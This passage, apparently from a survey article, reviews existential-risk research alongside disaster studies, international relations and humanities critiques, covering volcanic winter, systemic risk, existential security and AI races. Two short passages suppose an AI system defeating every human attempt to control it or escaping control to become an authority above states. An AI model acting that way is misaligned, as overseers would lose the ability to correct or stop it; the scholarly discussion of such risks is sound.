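| Ontological | Human biology and physical existence | People need food almost continuously |
| Passive | Omission | Governments have invested little in foods that could replace failed harvests |
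| Active | Negligence | Farming and diets worldwide depend on a few staple crops |
| Intentional | Somebody wants the weakness to exist | No clear example for food; nuclear forces ready to launch on a warning are the standard case |

In 1815, Tambora in Indonesia erupted with a magnitude of about 7, and harvests failed in parts of Europe and North America the following year. *Hazards with Escalation Potential* (Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues, 2023) puts the chance of an eruption at least this large at one in six per century. Gases from such an eruption would form droplets high in the atmosphere that reflect sunlight, cooling the surface and reducing rainfall, possibly for a decade or more. Farmland in the cooled regions is exposed, and so is everyone who relies on its crops, even in countries where the weather hardly changes. Current estimates suggest that the immediate food loss would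 equal what 1 to 2.9 billion people eat.

How many of them would starve depends on how much grain is stored, whether exporting countries keep selling it, and whether anyone can produce food without normal sunlight. Preparing in these areas would also help after a nuclear war or an asteroid impact that blocked the sunlight. The practical advantage of starting from vulnerability is that planners do not have to know which of the three disasters will come first.

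The distinction also clarifies a dispute about numbers. Sundaram and Mani report that Michael Cassidy and Lara Mani compared the one-in-six figure with Ord's 1 in 10,000 for volcanoes and accused him of wildly underestimating the risk. But the one-in-six figure is the probability of an eruption, while Ord's is the probability that an eruption will happen and destroy humanity's potential. If both were right, about one eruption of this size in 1,700 would be an existential catastrophe. Humanity recovered from Tambora, so a low figure is not absurd, but the real disagreement is about how a connected world of eight billion people would cope.

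Shahar Avin and colleagues, writing in the same 2018 special issue of *Futures*, would divide the case differently. In their scheme, the food system is the critical system affected, the atmosphere spreads the damage, and the lack of reserves or substitutes is a failure of mitigation. In their own example, an asteroid becomes a catastrophe if nobody can deflect it, its dust cloud covers a large area, and the loss of sunlight disrupts food production. This classification is better for finding weak points that several hazards share, while Liu and colleagues' is better for asking who left a weakness in place and who could remove it.

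Both schemes discourage the search for a single technical fix. Liu and colleagues warn that a simple remedy, such as more vaccine production capacity, could let politicians claim to have dealt with a danger while they leave harder problems alone. However, their categories are so broad that they cover ageing, flaws in computer chips and the decision to rebuild New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina. Liu and colleagues admit that the extra complexity makes a response harder to design. A government with a limited budget would still need a way to decide which vulnerability to reduce first.

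### Whether any of these risks is natural

The usual argument for giving volcanoes and asteroids low priority is that humanity has survived them for about 200,000 years. One formula for an event that has not happened in n years puts its annual probability at

P = 1/(3n)

With n set to 200,000 years, the formula gives a chance of extinction from natural causes of about two in a million a year. Nuclear weapons had existed for only 77 years in 2022, so the same formula gives about four in a thousand a year for them. Several existential-risk researchers, including Bostrom and Ord, have used humanity's long record of survival to rank natural risks well below man-made ones.

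Baum (2023), in *Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks*, objected that this long record is weak evidence about the danger today. The hazards have stayed roughly the same, but people now depend on power grids and global food trade, which early humans did not have. Civilization is only about 10,000 years old, and industrial civilization perhaps 200. The formula gives about 1 in 600 a year when applied to 200 years without a global collapse. This figure illustrates how little we can rule out from such a short record, and is not a serious estimate of the danger.

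Solar storms are Baum's clearest example. The great storm of 1859 disrupted the telegraph, but for most of human history the same storm would have harmed almost nobody. A similar one today could damage electricity networks and satellites. In 1967 a solar storm interfered with an American missile-warning system in Alaska, and US forces suspected that the Soviet Union was jamming it to prepare for an attack. Asteroids far too small to cause a global disaster directly could also start a nuclear war if someone mistook the explosion for a weapon. Baum counted seven asteroid or meteor impacts between 1990 and 2018 that prompted some kind of military reaction.

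Of the six natural hazards he reviewed, only stellar explosions did not depend on human activity, and their chance of threatening the Earth is about three in a billion a year. He suggested that researchers might abandon the distinction between natural and man-made global risks. This extends Kelman's view of disasters to the largest scale, and it appeared in *Natural Hazards*, a specialist journal that existential-risk researchers do not run.

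The argument is stronger for collapse than for extinction. If survivors would almost certainly rebuild, as Bostrom and Ord expect in most cases, then a collapse matters much less in the long run and the 200,000-year record becomes more relevant again. Baum and several colleagues had earlier been less hopeful about recovery. Someone who cares mainly about people now alive need not settle this question, because a collapse that killed half of them would be terrible whether or not the survivors rebuilt.

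### From single hazards to systemic risk

Systemic risk is the danger that a failure in one part of a connected system spreads until the whole system breaks down. In 2021 Lara Mani and colleagues used Liu, Lauta and Maas's idea of existential vulnerability to look for places where a moderate eruption could have this effect. They identified seven, including the Strait of Malacca, a major shipping route, and Taiwan, which makes many of the world's semiconductors. The 2010 eruption of Eyjafjallajökull in Iceland shut down air travel across northern Europe, although it ejected only about a two-thousandth of the material needed for a super-eruption. That shutdown was far from a global catastrophe, however, and Baum considers the effects of a worse disruption deeply uncertain.

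In 2025 Constantin Arnscheidt and colleagues combined these ideas in a more general framework. As Sundaram and Mani describe it, hazards may come from outside the global system, as asteroids do, or arise within it. These hazards interact with vulnerabilities, and connections between systems can amplify the damage. The framework also includes latent risk, which present activities create but becomes active only if the world changes in a certain way.

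Solar geoengineering could create a latent risk of this kind. If governments cooled the planet by injecting particles into the stratosphere, they would have to keep replacing the particles. If a pandemic interrupted this work, temperatures could jump while countries were already struggling with the disease. Researchers who assessed the pandemic and the geoengineering separately would miss this combined risk.

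This approach is closer to how disaster researchers think, but it makes the risks harder to manage. Luke Kemp and Catherine Rhodes found that international law usually deals with one hazard or class of hazards at a time, and often inadequately. Governance is even less clear for vulnerabilities that several hazards share. The approach also makes probabilities harder to estimate, because an analyst must consider how failures interact as well as how often each one starts.

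### "Climate Endgame" and its critics

In August 2022 Kemp and ten co-authors, including the prominent climate scientists Johan Rockström, Hans Joachim Schellnhuber and Timothy Lenton, published "Climate Endgame" in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They argued that researchers had neglected the worst outcomes of climate change and proposed four questions for study: whether warming could cause mass extinctions, how it might kill or sicken people on a very large scale, how vulnerable societies are to chains of events such as conflict and financial crisis, and how to combine the answers, along with other global dangers, in a single assessment. They also called for a special report on catastrophic climate change from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change.

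Kemp and his co-authors proposed the 25% threshold for a global catastrophe, which also had to severely disrupt critical systems such as food within years or decades. They kept the 10% threshold for "global decimation", which they thought the Black Death might have reached.

In *Connecting disciplines and decades*, a letter to the same journal, Kelman (2022) welcomed their call for research but thought it came late. He said that older work had already set out the article's core point in detail. He cited the theory of "normal accidents", which holds that complex and tightly connected systems will sometimes fail however carefully people run them. He also cited high-reliability theory, which examines how organisations avoid such failures, and publications in volcanology and human ecology from the same period. His complaint about the article's scholarship was partly fair, but Liu and colleagues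 had used the idea of normal accidents four years earlier, so existential-risk researchers had not missed it entirely.

Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022) answered the same day in *Reply to Kelman*. In another letter, Matthew Burgess, Roger Pielke and Justin Ritchie made nearly the opposite criticism, that climate research had already given too much attention to implausibly high emissions. Kelman and Burgess's group both took the article seriously enough to argue with it. The article's list of authors is better evidence of interest among climate scientists than the climate papers in Jehn and colleagues' survey.

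*The existential risk space of climate change* (2022) treats the definition used in existential-risk studies as only one of four ways to understand existential risk, alongside the IPCC's categories, the climate movement's view and ideas from the Covid-19 pandemic.

### The United Nations takes up the subject

In *Our Common Agenda*, his report on the future of international cooperation, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for an effort to define and identify extreme, catastrophic and existential risks. UNDRR and the International Science Council, which represents scientific organisations, responded with a 2023 briefing note by Stauffer and colleagues. In it, they asked which of the 302 hazards on the two bodies' earlier list could escalate into a global catastrophe.

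Its authors surveyed experts from groups linked to UNDRR and used 254 responses. They ranked hazards by the level of agreement among the people who answered. All 26 respondents who considered international armed conflict thought it could escalate, for a score of 100%. Flash floods scored 49%, with 38 in favour and 39 against. The ten highest-scoring hazards were:

- volcanic gases and aerosols
- deadly pandemics
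- antimicrobial resistance
- harmful algal blooms
- nuclear weapons and nuclear winter
- radiation
- infrastructure disruption
- failures and attacks involving internet-connected devices
- international armed conflict
- environmental damage from conflict

Respondents also pointed out that the original list omitted climate change and AI, so the note discussed both as forces that could create or worsen other hazards.

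The list is a useful record of expert opinion, but it does not rank hazards by how dangerous they are. It includes algal blooms and omits asteroids, which suggests some caution about the method. A hazard needed only five responses to qualify, so one that a few people agreed on could place above one that many people had considered and disagreed about.

The note adopted only part of the vocabulary of existential-risk studies. It defined existential risks as events that could cause human extinction or the irreversible collapse of society worldwide, and left out the loss of humanity's potential. It used disaster studies' distinction between hazard, exposure and vulnerability but began with hazards, partly because the literature on existential risk did so. It also recommended concentrating resources on the most critical threats, arguing that preparing for realistic worst cases improves resilience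 to every disaster. This argument is plausible for grain reserves or hospitals but less convincing for floods and house fires. The recommendation also conflicts with Kelman's concern for small disasters that large-scale planning overlooks.

The note was not an independent endorsement either. Four of its seven authors came from CSER or the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, a Swiss organisation that paid for the literature review and the survey. The other three worked at UNDRR, the International Science Council and University College London. Sundaram and Mani, two of the four, also wrote the review that UNDRR and the International Science Council commissioned as background for the note. That review came out in May 2025, almost two years after the note.

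UNDRR followed the note with an event on its implications for research, the *Global Risk Dialogue*, and a second event on governance in November 2023, which the German disaster-reduction network DKKV also advertised. These meetings brought the topic to professional disaster managers but did not commit any government to anything.

### When nobody survives

Vulnerability analysis has least to offer when a hazard would kill everyone whatever precautions they took, including building codes and food reserves. Liu and colleagues concede this for a hypothetical physics experiment that makes the Earth's surroundings uninhabitable, and Baum for a nearby stellar explosion. If people cause the hazard, the approach can still explain why they took the risk and who failed to stop them, but it can't do this for a stellar explosion, which has no human cause.

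Few of the dangers on the field's lists are so absolute. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh points out in the 2025 review *Extinction of the human species* that, to cause extinction, a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone across a wide range of environments and leave the survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce. After a volcanic winter or a nuclear war, the survivors' ability to do so would depend on food, shelter and cooperation, which disaster researchers know how to study. The difficult case is an AI system that could defeat every human attempt to control it. Resilience might gain people time, but such a system could look for whatever weaknesses remained.

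Kelman's definition of a disaster, "a situation requiring outside help", is also hard to apply at this scale, because no one is outside a global disaster and nobody is left to help after extinction. He still counts pandemics and a possible major meteorite strike as disasters, and does not put them in a separate class.

Existential-risk researchers have done most of the work connecting their field with disaster studies. Some have used disaster research to criticise their own field. In *Democratising Risk*, for example, Cremer and Kemp (2021) accused it of departing from best practice in disaster risk reduction. Disaster scholars have engaged much less with existential risk. *Natural hazards and climate change are not drivers of disasters*, a 2021 paper, restates the discipline's case that exposure and vulnerability cause most losses, and that case needs no special category for threats to humanity's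 future. Kelman's letter shows no hostility to research on extinction, but it explains why disaster scholars take little interest in it: they believe they already have a theory that covers disasters of every size.

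## International relations and the security of humanity

Scholars of international relations put survival at the centre of their subject decades before Bostrom defined existential risk, but they usually meant the survival of states. The British theorist Martin Wight wrote in 1966 that "international theory is the theory of survival". Kenneth Waltz, who founded a leading American theory of the late Cold War, reasoned that states can safely pursue other goals only once their survival is secure. Considine (2025) surveys these theories and their critics in *Thinking through and beyond survival in a nuclear age*, and finds that later schools argued about whose survival matters and how to achieve it, while hardly anyone examined survival itself as a goal.

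A nuclear-armed government protects its country by threatening a war that might destroy it. Considine finds the same paradox in international law. In 1996 the International Court of Justice could not say definitively whether using nuclear weapons would be unlawful when "the very survival of a State would be at stake". The exception depends on the survival of one state, although a large nuclear war could also starve people in countries that took no part in it.

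### Nuclear realism

By the 1950s some writers had decided that states could no longer provide security. In *Reclaiming nuclear politics?*, van Munster and Sylvest (2014) call four of them "nuclear realists": the German philosopher Günther Anders, the American critic of technology Lewis Mumford, the British philosopher Bertrand Russell and John Herz, a German-born scholar of international relations. They never formed a school, and none used the name.

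They argued that the hydrogen bomb had broken the link between war and policy. A weapon is a means to an end, but this one would destroy whatever its owner was fighting for. Anders thought the bomb was too big to be a weapon. Diplomats had always relied on war as a last resort, so the bomb also undermined traditional diplomacy and the balance of power.

Herz conceded in 1959 that deterrence had worked so far. But it depended on sane leaders who read one another's intentions correctly, and on officials who were not trigger-happy. Russell compared deterrence to the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. He meant to show that the game was suicidal. A year later, Herman Kahn, a strategist at RAND, used the same comparison to argue for automatic resolve.

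Russell and Herz differed about the remedy. Russell wanted a world government with a monopoly of force. In the late 1940s he had argued that the United States should threaten the Soviet Union with atomic bombs to make it submit. Herz considered detailed plans for such institutions premature. He wanted the superpowers to reduce the danger of war first, by limiting their aims and coexisting peacefully, so that people could gradually learn to see humanity as one group in shared danger. He called this outlook universalism and warned that others could exploit it for purposes that were not universal.

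Hans Morgenthau, probably the best-known American realist, came to similar conclusions a little later. In a 1961 essay he complained that people treated nuclear death as more of the mass destruction they already knew, although it would change the meaning of human existence. He argued that if no one survives, people cannot hope that others will remember them or continue their work. Samuel Scheffler made much the same argument half a century later and received far more attention from philosophers.

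Existential-risk researchers tend to remember the period for its scientists and campaigners and have largely forgotten its political theory. In their short history of the field, Jehn and colleagues mention the atomic scientists' warnings and Russell's connection with anti-nuclear demonstrations. Security scholars also neglected that theory. Van Munster and Sylvest wrote their article to bring it back to their colleagues' attention, and found that *Security Dialogue*, a leading journal for critical work on security, had published only four articles on nuclear issues since the end of the Cold War.

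### Whose survival, and from what

Nathan Sears, a Canadian political scientist, brought international relations and existential-risk studies together in *Existential Security* (2020), which proposed a security policy to protect humankind from dangers of its own making that could cause the collapse of civilization or worse. The policy would cover nuclear war and engineered pandemics but not asteroids.

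Sears compared this with two existing frameworks. National security protects a state, while human security, which the United Nations promoted in the 1990s, protects individuals from dangers such as hunger and violence. Sears thought both had serious limitations, and warned that treating a global danger as a national security issue could make it worse. For example, a government that fears a rival's weapons may build more of its own and so raise the risk for everyone.

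In *International Politics in the Age of Existential Threats* (*Journal of Global Security Studies*, 2021), Sears gave a historical reason for the change. He adapted the American political scientist Daniel Deudney's theory that the available means of destruction determine which political arrangements can keep people safe. Herz had described part of this history in 1957. Castles protected people until gunpowder made their walls useless, and territorial states with defended borders then took over that role. Nuclear missiles can cross any border. Sears concluded that war, the balance of power and self-help by independent states no longer suit the dangers people face, and that security now has to mean the survival of humanity.

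The comparison with castles has a weakness. Rulers with cannon and larger territories could conquer those who relied on old walls, so better-protected political units replaced weaker ones. States that leave humanity in danger have no such rival to replace them. Sears gives good reasons to think that people need new institutions, but that need is not enough to create them.

### Deudney's case against leaving Earth

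In *Dark skies* (2020), Deudney applied his own theory to space and argued that colonies there would be a severe danger, and that people had already made nuclear war more likely by using space as a corridor for missiles. Many other writers on human survival see settlements on other planets as insurance against a disaster on Earth, though Thorstad doubted that they would help much against the largest risks.

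Milligan (2024), in *Is Space Expansion the Road to Dystopia?*, identifies four main worries in the book:

- Weapons in space would increase the risk of nuclear war on Earth.
- Building and running space infrastructure might require an authoritarian world state.
- Governments could use technology for deflecting asteroids to aim them at an enemy.
- A colony on Mars might eventually fight a war with Earth that threatened civilization.

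The last worry is relevant to the insurance argument because a colony can preserve humanity only if it can survive without Earth, and that independence also gives it less to lose by attacking Earth.

Tony Milligan, a philosopher at King's College London, accepts that activity in space carries strategic risks but sees no compelling reason to expect disaster. Nearly all rocket technology has military uses, so a device that could redirect asteroids would pose a familiar problem. He adds that staying on Earth is not safe either, since Earth is already in crisis and research on other planets can help people understand its climate. This is a fair answer to anyone who wants to stop all exploration, but it is less effective against Deudney's narrower point that settlement could create risks as large as those it was meant to protect against.

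A blog review, also called *Dark Skies* (2023), praises most of the book as careful scholarship but finds little support for the claim that Deudney's own policies would turn out better. The reviewer counts himself among Deudney's adversaries. Few longtermists seem to have read the book. *Summary of and thoughts on Dark Skies by Daniel Deudney*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that few people in the movement appeared to have engaged with it, although it challenges one of their more familiar hopes.

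### Securitization and who speaks for humanity

Sears took his account of security from securitization theory, which Ole Wæver set out in 1995 and developed with Barry Buzan and Jaap de Wilde in 1998. The three are known as the Copenhagen School. In their account, someone with authority declares that something people value, such as a state, faces a threat to its existence, and demands exceptional measures. If the audience accepts the demand, the issue becomes a security issue, whether or not the threat is real. Buzan and Wæver later used "macrosecuritization" for claims made on behalf of something larger than a state, such as a civilization or all of humanity.

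Wæver meant the theory partly as a warning. Scholars wanted to call poverty and pollution security problems so that governments would take them more seriously, and he thought they had overlooked how the language of enemies and emergencies would affect those subjects. *Climate Change and Global Security* (2022) lists what critics fear when governments treat climate change this way: more executive power, suspended rights, secrecy, state violence and a weaker rule of law.

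Sears used the theory more hopefully, to ask how states could treat a danger to everyone as an emergency. His doctoral dissertation examined why they usually fail. According to the abstract in *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, a memorial post on the Effective Altruism Forum, he studied the attempt to put atomic energy under international control (1942–1946), the Biological Weapons Convention (1968–1972) and artificial intelligence since 2014. Joint action became possible when the great powers agreed to describe a danger as a threat to humanity, but they put national power first when they feared each other more than the danger. Sears thought the outcome depended on the stability of the distribution of power, the strength and interests of the domestic groups making security claims, and the beliefs of political leaders.

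Hobson and Corry (2023, *Existential security*) welcomed Sears's work as one of the first systematic attempts to connect existential risk with security. They thought most researchers in the field had treated security as self-evidently good without asking what could be justified in its name. But they thought Sears had underestimated the implications of borrowing the concept.

Tom Hobson and Olaf Corry argue that anyone who wants to secure humanity must first decide what humanity is and what its survival requires. No institution represents all of humanity, so in practice powerful states and the experts who advise them would decide. Governments have a poor record here, since colonial ones excluded whole peoples from "humanity" as savages, and more recent ones have justified wars in its name. Treating humanity's survival as a security issue, or "securitizing" it, would then entitle these states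 and experts to take exceptional measures. Hobson and Corry conclude that existential security could become the practice of "a global security elite" within the existing international hierarchy.

They add that risks differ from threats. An emergency declared against an invading army can end when the army withdraws. A risk is only a condition that might make harm possible later, so a government that tried to remove every such condition would never finish. Their example, Bostrom's "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019), shows how far this reasoning can go. It considers what might happen if a technology let almost anyone destroy civilization, and in one of its scenarios everyone wears a device that watches them constantly. Bostrom described this as something that might be necessary in such a world, not as a policy for today.

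### The reply open to Sears

Sears died at 35 in a fire in Montreal in March 2023. The day before, at the International Studies Association's annual conference, he had presented a paper on why states fail to securitize existential threats. Hobson and Corry's article appeared that September in a special section in his memory, so he could not answer them, but his published work suggests a reply.

Governments already claim emergency powers in the name of national security, and in Sears's cases that claim defeated action to protect humanity. Refusing to speak of humanity's security would leave the claims of national security unchallenged. In another paper, Sears measured eight leading states by their capacity to destroy humanity through nuclear war, climate change or AI. Only the United States, Russia and China met the standard, and he argued that this gave them a greater share of the responsibility.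 He did not cast the great powers as humanity's guardians. On this view, securing humanity first requires the strongest states to restrain themselves.

This is a good reply to the charge that existential security needs a world state. It is a weaker reply to the worry about hierarchy, because an agreement among three powers leaves everyone else dependent on their good faith. Haydn Belfield, a colleague at CSER, asks in the tribute *Nathan Sears* (2023) whether the Biological Weapons Convention should count as a success, since the Soviet Union signed it and then ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. Belfield suggests the limits on anti-ballistic missiles as a better example of cooperation.

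Sears had already accepted part of the criticism about who counts as humanity. In a 2020 conversation that Belfield quotes, he called his own work "guilty of papering-over difference". He noted that his bibliographies cited mostly white, English-speaking men, and that different communities might prioritize different threats. He still wanted existential risk to be a global priority, but said this would require "a truly global discussion".

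### Whose world is ending

Sears was responding to a 2020 article in the journal *International Relations* by Audra Mitchell and Aadita Chaudhury. They argued that white, Western writers who warn of "the end of the world", including some who write on existential risk, treat their own world as the only one. Colonization and slavery had already destroyed the worlds of many Indigenous and Black peoples, whose descendants survived and still imagine futures of their own. A theory that puts every catastrophe in the future leaves out the ones these peoples suffered, and those who use it may learn nothing from how they survived.

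Extinction would end those futures too, so the history they describe doesn't justify ignoring it. That history matters more for setting priorities. A mine or rising seas could end a small people's language and way of life long before anything threatens humanity as a whole, and a ranking by total deaths would put that loss near the bottom.

Mitchell raised a deeper objection in the *European Journal of International Relations* in 2017. She argued that, since the debates over nuclear winter, scholars of international relations had treated extinction as death on the largest possible scale. She thought this was a mistake because extinction also ends the possibility that a form of life will continue and change. Parfit had reached a related conclusion by counting the future people who would be lost. Mitchell was also concerned with other species and with a universe that does not revolve around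 humans, so her argument offers no comparable way to decide what to protect first.

She also co-wrote "Planet Politics", a 2016 manifesto in the journal *Millennium*, with Anthony Burke, Stefanie Fishel, Simon Dalby and Daniel Levine. They argued that a discipline built around states was failing to respond to the destruction of the living planet. Among other reforms, they proposed an Earth System Council, comparable to the UN Security Council, that would represent scientists, ecosystems and groups of species alongside states. They also wanted international law to recognise crimes against biodiversity.

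David Chandler, Erika Cudworth and Stephen Hobden replied in the same journal that the manifesto was authoritarian and would take politics out of environmental decisions. In their view, it abandoned the state only to bring back global management from above. Hobson and Corry later made a very similar charge against Sears, though the manifesto aimed to protect the Earth. Somebody would have to decide who represents a coral reef, which cannot object to the choice. Critics who reject every central authority still need some other way to stop a country whose emissions or weapons endanger the rest.

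### Why donors had so much influence

Daniel Drezner, a political scientist at Tufts University's Fletcher School, taught a course on the end of the world and what comes after. In April 2024, after the course finished, he wrote in his newsletter about why preventing disasters is politically hard. He argued that people react better to urgent crises than to emerging ones, that few organisations exist mainly to prevent disasters, and that voters seldom reward politicians for a disaster that did not happen.

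Drezner used the same kind of reasoning to explain the influence of longtermism and of effective accelerationism, whose supporters want AI to advance as fast as possible. Preventing extinction benefits everyone a little and nobody in particular, so few interest groups form around it. When few people take part, anyone willing to spend money can greatly influence the debate. Rich donors are free to worry about the distant future, and in Drezner's view many of them drew their ideas from bad science fiction.

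Drezner called these philosophies absurd in their extreme forms, but he granted that some of their premises were reasonable. He wanted scholars to develop better ideas, and other foundations to fund them, because he thought researchers would otherwise drift towards the existing donors and hesitate to contradict them. His explanation of why so few groups compete is persuasive even without his low opinion of the donors' reading. The evidence that money silences criticism is weaker, since Hobson was working at CSER, a donor-backed centre, when he and Corry criticised the field's understanding of security.

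### The missing literature on great-power war

Great-power conflict is the most obvious shared subject for international relations and existential-risk studies, yet Jehn and colleagues found no document in their survey that examined it from the standpoint of global catastrophic risk. Their search terms partly explain this, because international-relations scholars write about great-power war constantly. In *War and International Politics*, published in the leading journal *International Security*, Mearsheimer (2025) argues that war is the dominant feature of the international system because politics always carries a possibility of violence. His argument does not require a concept of existential risk.

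Some authors outside the main journals connect existential risk to international relations. *Why Existential Risks Matter in International Relations*, published by E-International Relations, warns that a war between any two nuclear powers could escalate without either side intending it. In *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), of MGIMO University in Moscow, apply Sears's question to nuclear weapons and climate change. They find that policymakers who work within a system of states tend to "eternalize" dangers that threaten everyone.

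The fullest recent use of Sears's idea is *Addressing Humanity's failure to establish Existential Security* (2025), by Rhys Lewis-Jones of Cardiff University. It draws on both traditions, citing Herz, Russell and Morgenthau alongside Bostrom and Baum. Lewis-Jones asks why nuclear-armed states keep weapons that endanger their own survival. He argues that the weapons have become part of how these states see themselves, so disarmament would threaten their identity even if it made them safer. He wants the great powers to replace the American-led order with a system of common security, in which rivals seek safety with each other. But he also says that existential security will succeed only if states come to regard it as part of their national interest, which returns to the problem Sears was trying to solve.

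Lewis-Jones cites a war game about Taiwan in which 3 of 15 rounds ended in a large nuclear exchange, with hundreds of millions of casualties. Such games show how a disaster could happen but do not measure how likely it is. Very little research connects the chance that a crisis between great powers leads to war with the chance that such a war ruins civilization.

Sears's 2020 article is the most cited in *Global Policy*'s series for early-career researchers, according to the series editors, Lecavalier and Stiles (2023). EconPapers lists only nine citations of it, though that index misses much of political science. Sears's ideas have reached specialist journals, but *International Security* and similar journals still deal mainly with the survival of states.

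### Artificial intelligence and the return of national security

AI may change this, since some people now describe it as both a prize for the strongest state and a danger to everyone. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) lists at least six works since 2019 that link AI to catastrophic risks such as great-power conflict. One group of researchers modelled a technology race and found that investment in safety can increase the danger, because it encourages competitors to deploy immature systems sooner. The danger was especially high when competitors were closely matched.

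Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, complain that scholars of international relations have mostly studied narrow AI, systems built for particular tasks. They argue that a race to build AI far more capable than people would carry three dangers. The United States might lose. The race might also start a war, because AI is much harder to count than missiles and each side could wrongly believe it was ahead. A secret cyberattack might weaken a country before a confrontation without its leaders knowing.

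The first two dangers that Rendall and colleagues describe are familiar from earlier arms races. The third is that people lose control of AI altogether. Realists describe the international system as anarchy because no authority stands above states. A state with a decisive lead in AI could become such an authority, but so could an AI system that had escaped human control. This argument puts a central concern of existential-risk studies into terms that any scholar of international relations would recognise. Rendall and colleagues recommend that the United States work on safety, both alone and with China, which they do not think is yet set on racing to superintelligence.

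Others have chosen the national frame that Sears distrusted. In 2024 a commission of the US Congress recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to develop human-level AI before China does. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025) uses securitization theory to explain why such proposals can succeed. People's experience of ordinary commercial AI may contradict a claim that it is a mortal danger, but nobody has experience of a far more powerful system, so people have less reason to resist a warning about one. Rivalry between states makes them even more receptive to such warnings.

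*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks and two co-authors, recommends viewing AI "through a national security lens". They propose that states deter one another from reckless projects by threatening to sabotage those projects, much as nuclear powers deter attack by threatening retaliation. Sears might have accepted the aim, since the threat is meant to restrain every competitor, including the strongest. But this deterrence works only if each government can tell when a rival's project has become dangerous, and Rendall and colleagues argue that nobody can yet measure AI capabilities reliably.

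## Criticism from science and technology studies and the humanities

Scholars in science and technology studies (STS) study how people produce scientific knowledge and new technology, and how money, politics and institutions affect both. They ask where assumptions come from, such as the assumption that AI development is a race with a finish line that somebody will cross. In UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed, who works partly in this field, gives an example from the 1980s, when Japan planned a large AI programme to make up for its shrinking workforce and help care for old people. By her account, people in the US military and at Stanford presented this, on little evidence, as an attempt to take over the world, and others used the story to raise money for American military research on AI.

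An STS scholar asks who called the Japanese programme a threat and why others believed them, whereas a risk analyst might ask how likely it was to succeed. On existential risk, the STS scholar asks who decides what would be a catastrophe for humanity, with what authority, and which futures they treat as given. In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) borrow the philosopher Alfred Nordmann's term "speculative ethics" to describe a common mistake, in which someone says that certain consequences would follow if a technology became possible, and people are soon debating those consequences as though the technology were already known to be possible.

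Critics from STS and the humanities accuse existential-risk researchers of promoting the wrong values, using the wrong methods and letting the wrong people decide. Each charge needs its own evidence, though critics often make all three together.

### The techno-utopian approach

*Democratising Risk* makes the best-known case for all three charges, and it came from inside the field. Carla Zoe Cremer, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Luke Kemp, then at CSER in Cambridge, released it as a preprint in December 2021. A revised version appeared as a book chapter in 2024.

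Cremer and Kemp criticise what they call the "techno-utopian approach", a combination of transhumanism, total utilitarianism and strong longtermism. People who accept all three believe that a technologically advanced future could contain enormous value, that failing to reach it would be an existential catastrophe, and that preventing this failure is an overwhelming duty. Cremer and Kemp present the approach as an ideal type, so an author can fit it without accepting every part. To show its influence, they report that Bostrom's papers of 2002 and 2013 had 1,046 citations between them by May 2021, while Liu, Lauta and Maas's paper on vulnerability had 24. The comparison is rough because the vulnerability paper was only three years old and because people also cite Bostrom's founding definition of existential risk to reject it.

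### Values built into the definition

In 2013 Bostrom listed failure to reach "technological maturity" among the forms of existential catastrophe. He defined technological maturity as a level of technology that gives people close to the maximum possible economic productivity and control over nature. *Democratising Risk* points out the odd consequence that if people lived sustainably and equitably for the next billion years without major technological progress, that would be an existential catastrophe, just as extinction in a nuclear war would be.

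Few people would put those two outcomes in the same category, and Cremer and Kemp cite surveys to show how unusual the underlying views are. In one survey, 23.6% of philosophers were consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, and only some consequentialists are total utilitarians. In a 2007 survey of a transhumanist association, 90% of the 760 respondents were men.

Ord's definition avoids naming a goal. He proposes that humanity first make itself safe and then hold a "Long Reflection" on what its potential is. Cremer and Kemp object that people must know what their potential is before they can tell what threatens it. A transhumanist would see a permanent halt to new technology as a disaster, while someone else might welcome it. Cremer and Kemp recommend separating the study of how catastrophe or extinction could happen from the ethics of extinction and the ethics of different kinds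 of society.

This separation can work for extinction, as the US Congress's narrower definition shows. It works less well for a permanent worldwide dictatorship, which people with very different moral views would want to prevent. Cremer and Kemp partly allow for this by suggesting that researchers start with dystopias that are bad under most theories of value.

The surveys found few total utilitarians, but this does not show that concern about extinction is rare. Scheffler and Frick, for example, think extinction would be terrible for reasons that have nothing to do with adding up happiness. The objection that existential-risk studies relies on the wrong values succeeds against Bostrom's definition of existential risk, but it gives no reason to stop studying extinction.

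Joshua Schuster and Derek Woods, who work in the environmental humanities, criticise the same definition in *Calamity Theory: Three Critiques of Existential Risk* (2021). They explain their objections in an interview on the podcast The Good Robot, *Transhumanism and Existential Risk with Josh Schuster and Derek Woods*. The hosts summarise these as objections to how the field treats intelligence, genocide and history.

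Bostrom's phrase "Earth-originating intelligent life" makes intelligence the thing to protect. Schuster and Woods complain that he understands intelligence narrowly, as scientific reasoning, and leaves out its emotional, social and artistic forms. They also find it ironic that superintelligence is both the worst danger on his list and the goal he hopes to reach. These views are compatible, since he can hope for a good superintelligence and fear a bad one, and together they explain why he would rather make superintelligence safe than do without it.

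Schuster and Woods's objection about genocide is harder to answer, and resembles Mitchell and Chaudhury's complaint about catastrophes that have already happened. Bostrom only labels genocide as local, but a researcher who then ranks dangers by the number of future lives at stake will put every past genocide far below a small change in the probability of extinction. Schuster and Woods think this ranking uses an imagined event to diminish real ones, such as colonial massacres and the wars of the twentieth century. They want people who speculate about the future to begin with that history.

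They add that the field has neglected the extinctions that have already happened, and cite the Indigenous writer Winona LaDuke's argument that wherever animals disappear, people have usually suffered oppression too. They make a related point about "value alignment", the effort to give AI systems human values. Humans have never aligned their own values with the interests of other animals, they argue, so researchers could study that conflict to learn how a more powerful species treats a weaker one.

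Schuster and Woods acknowledge that they focused on the early philosophical model and that many people in the field now do policy-relevant analysis that does not depend on it. Their criticism therefore applies better to Bostrom and Ord than to someone estimating how much food would survive a volcanic winter.

### TESCREAL and the problem of ancestry

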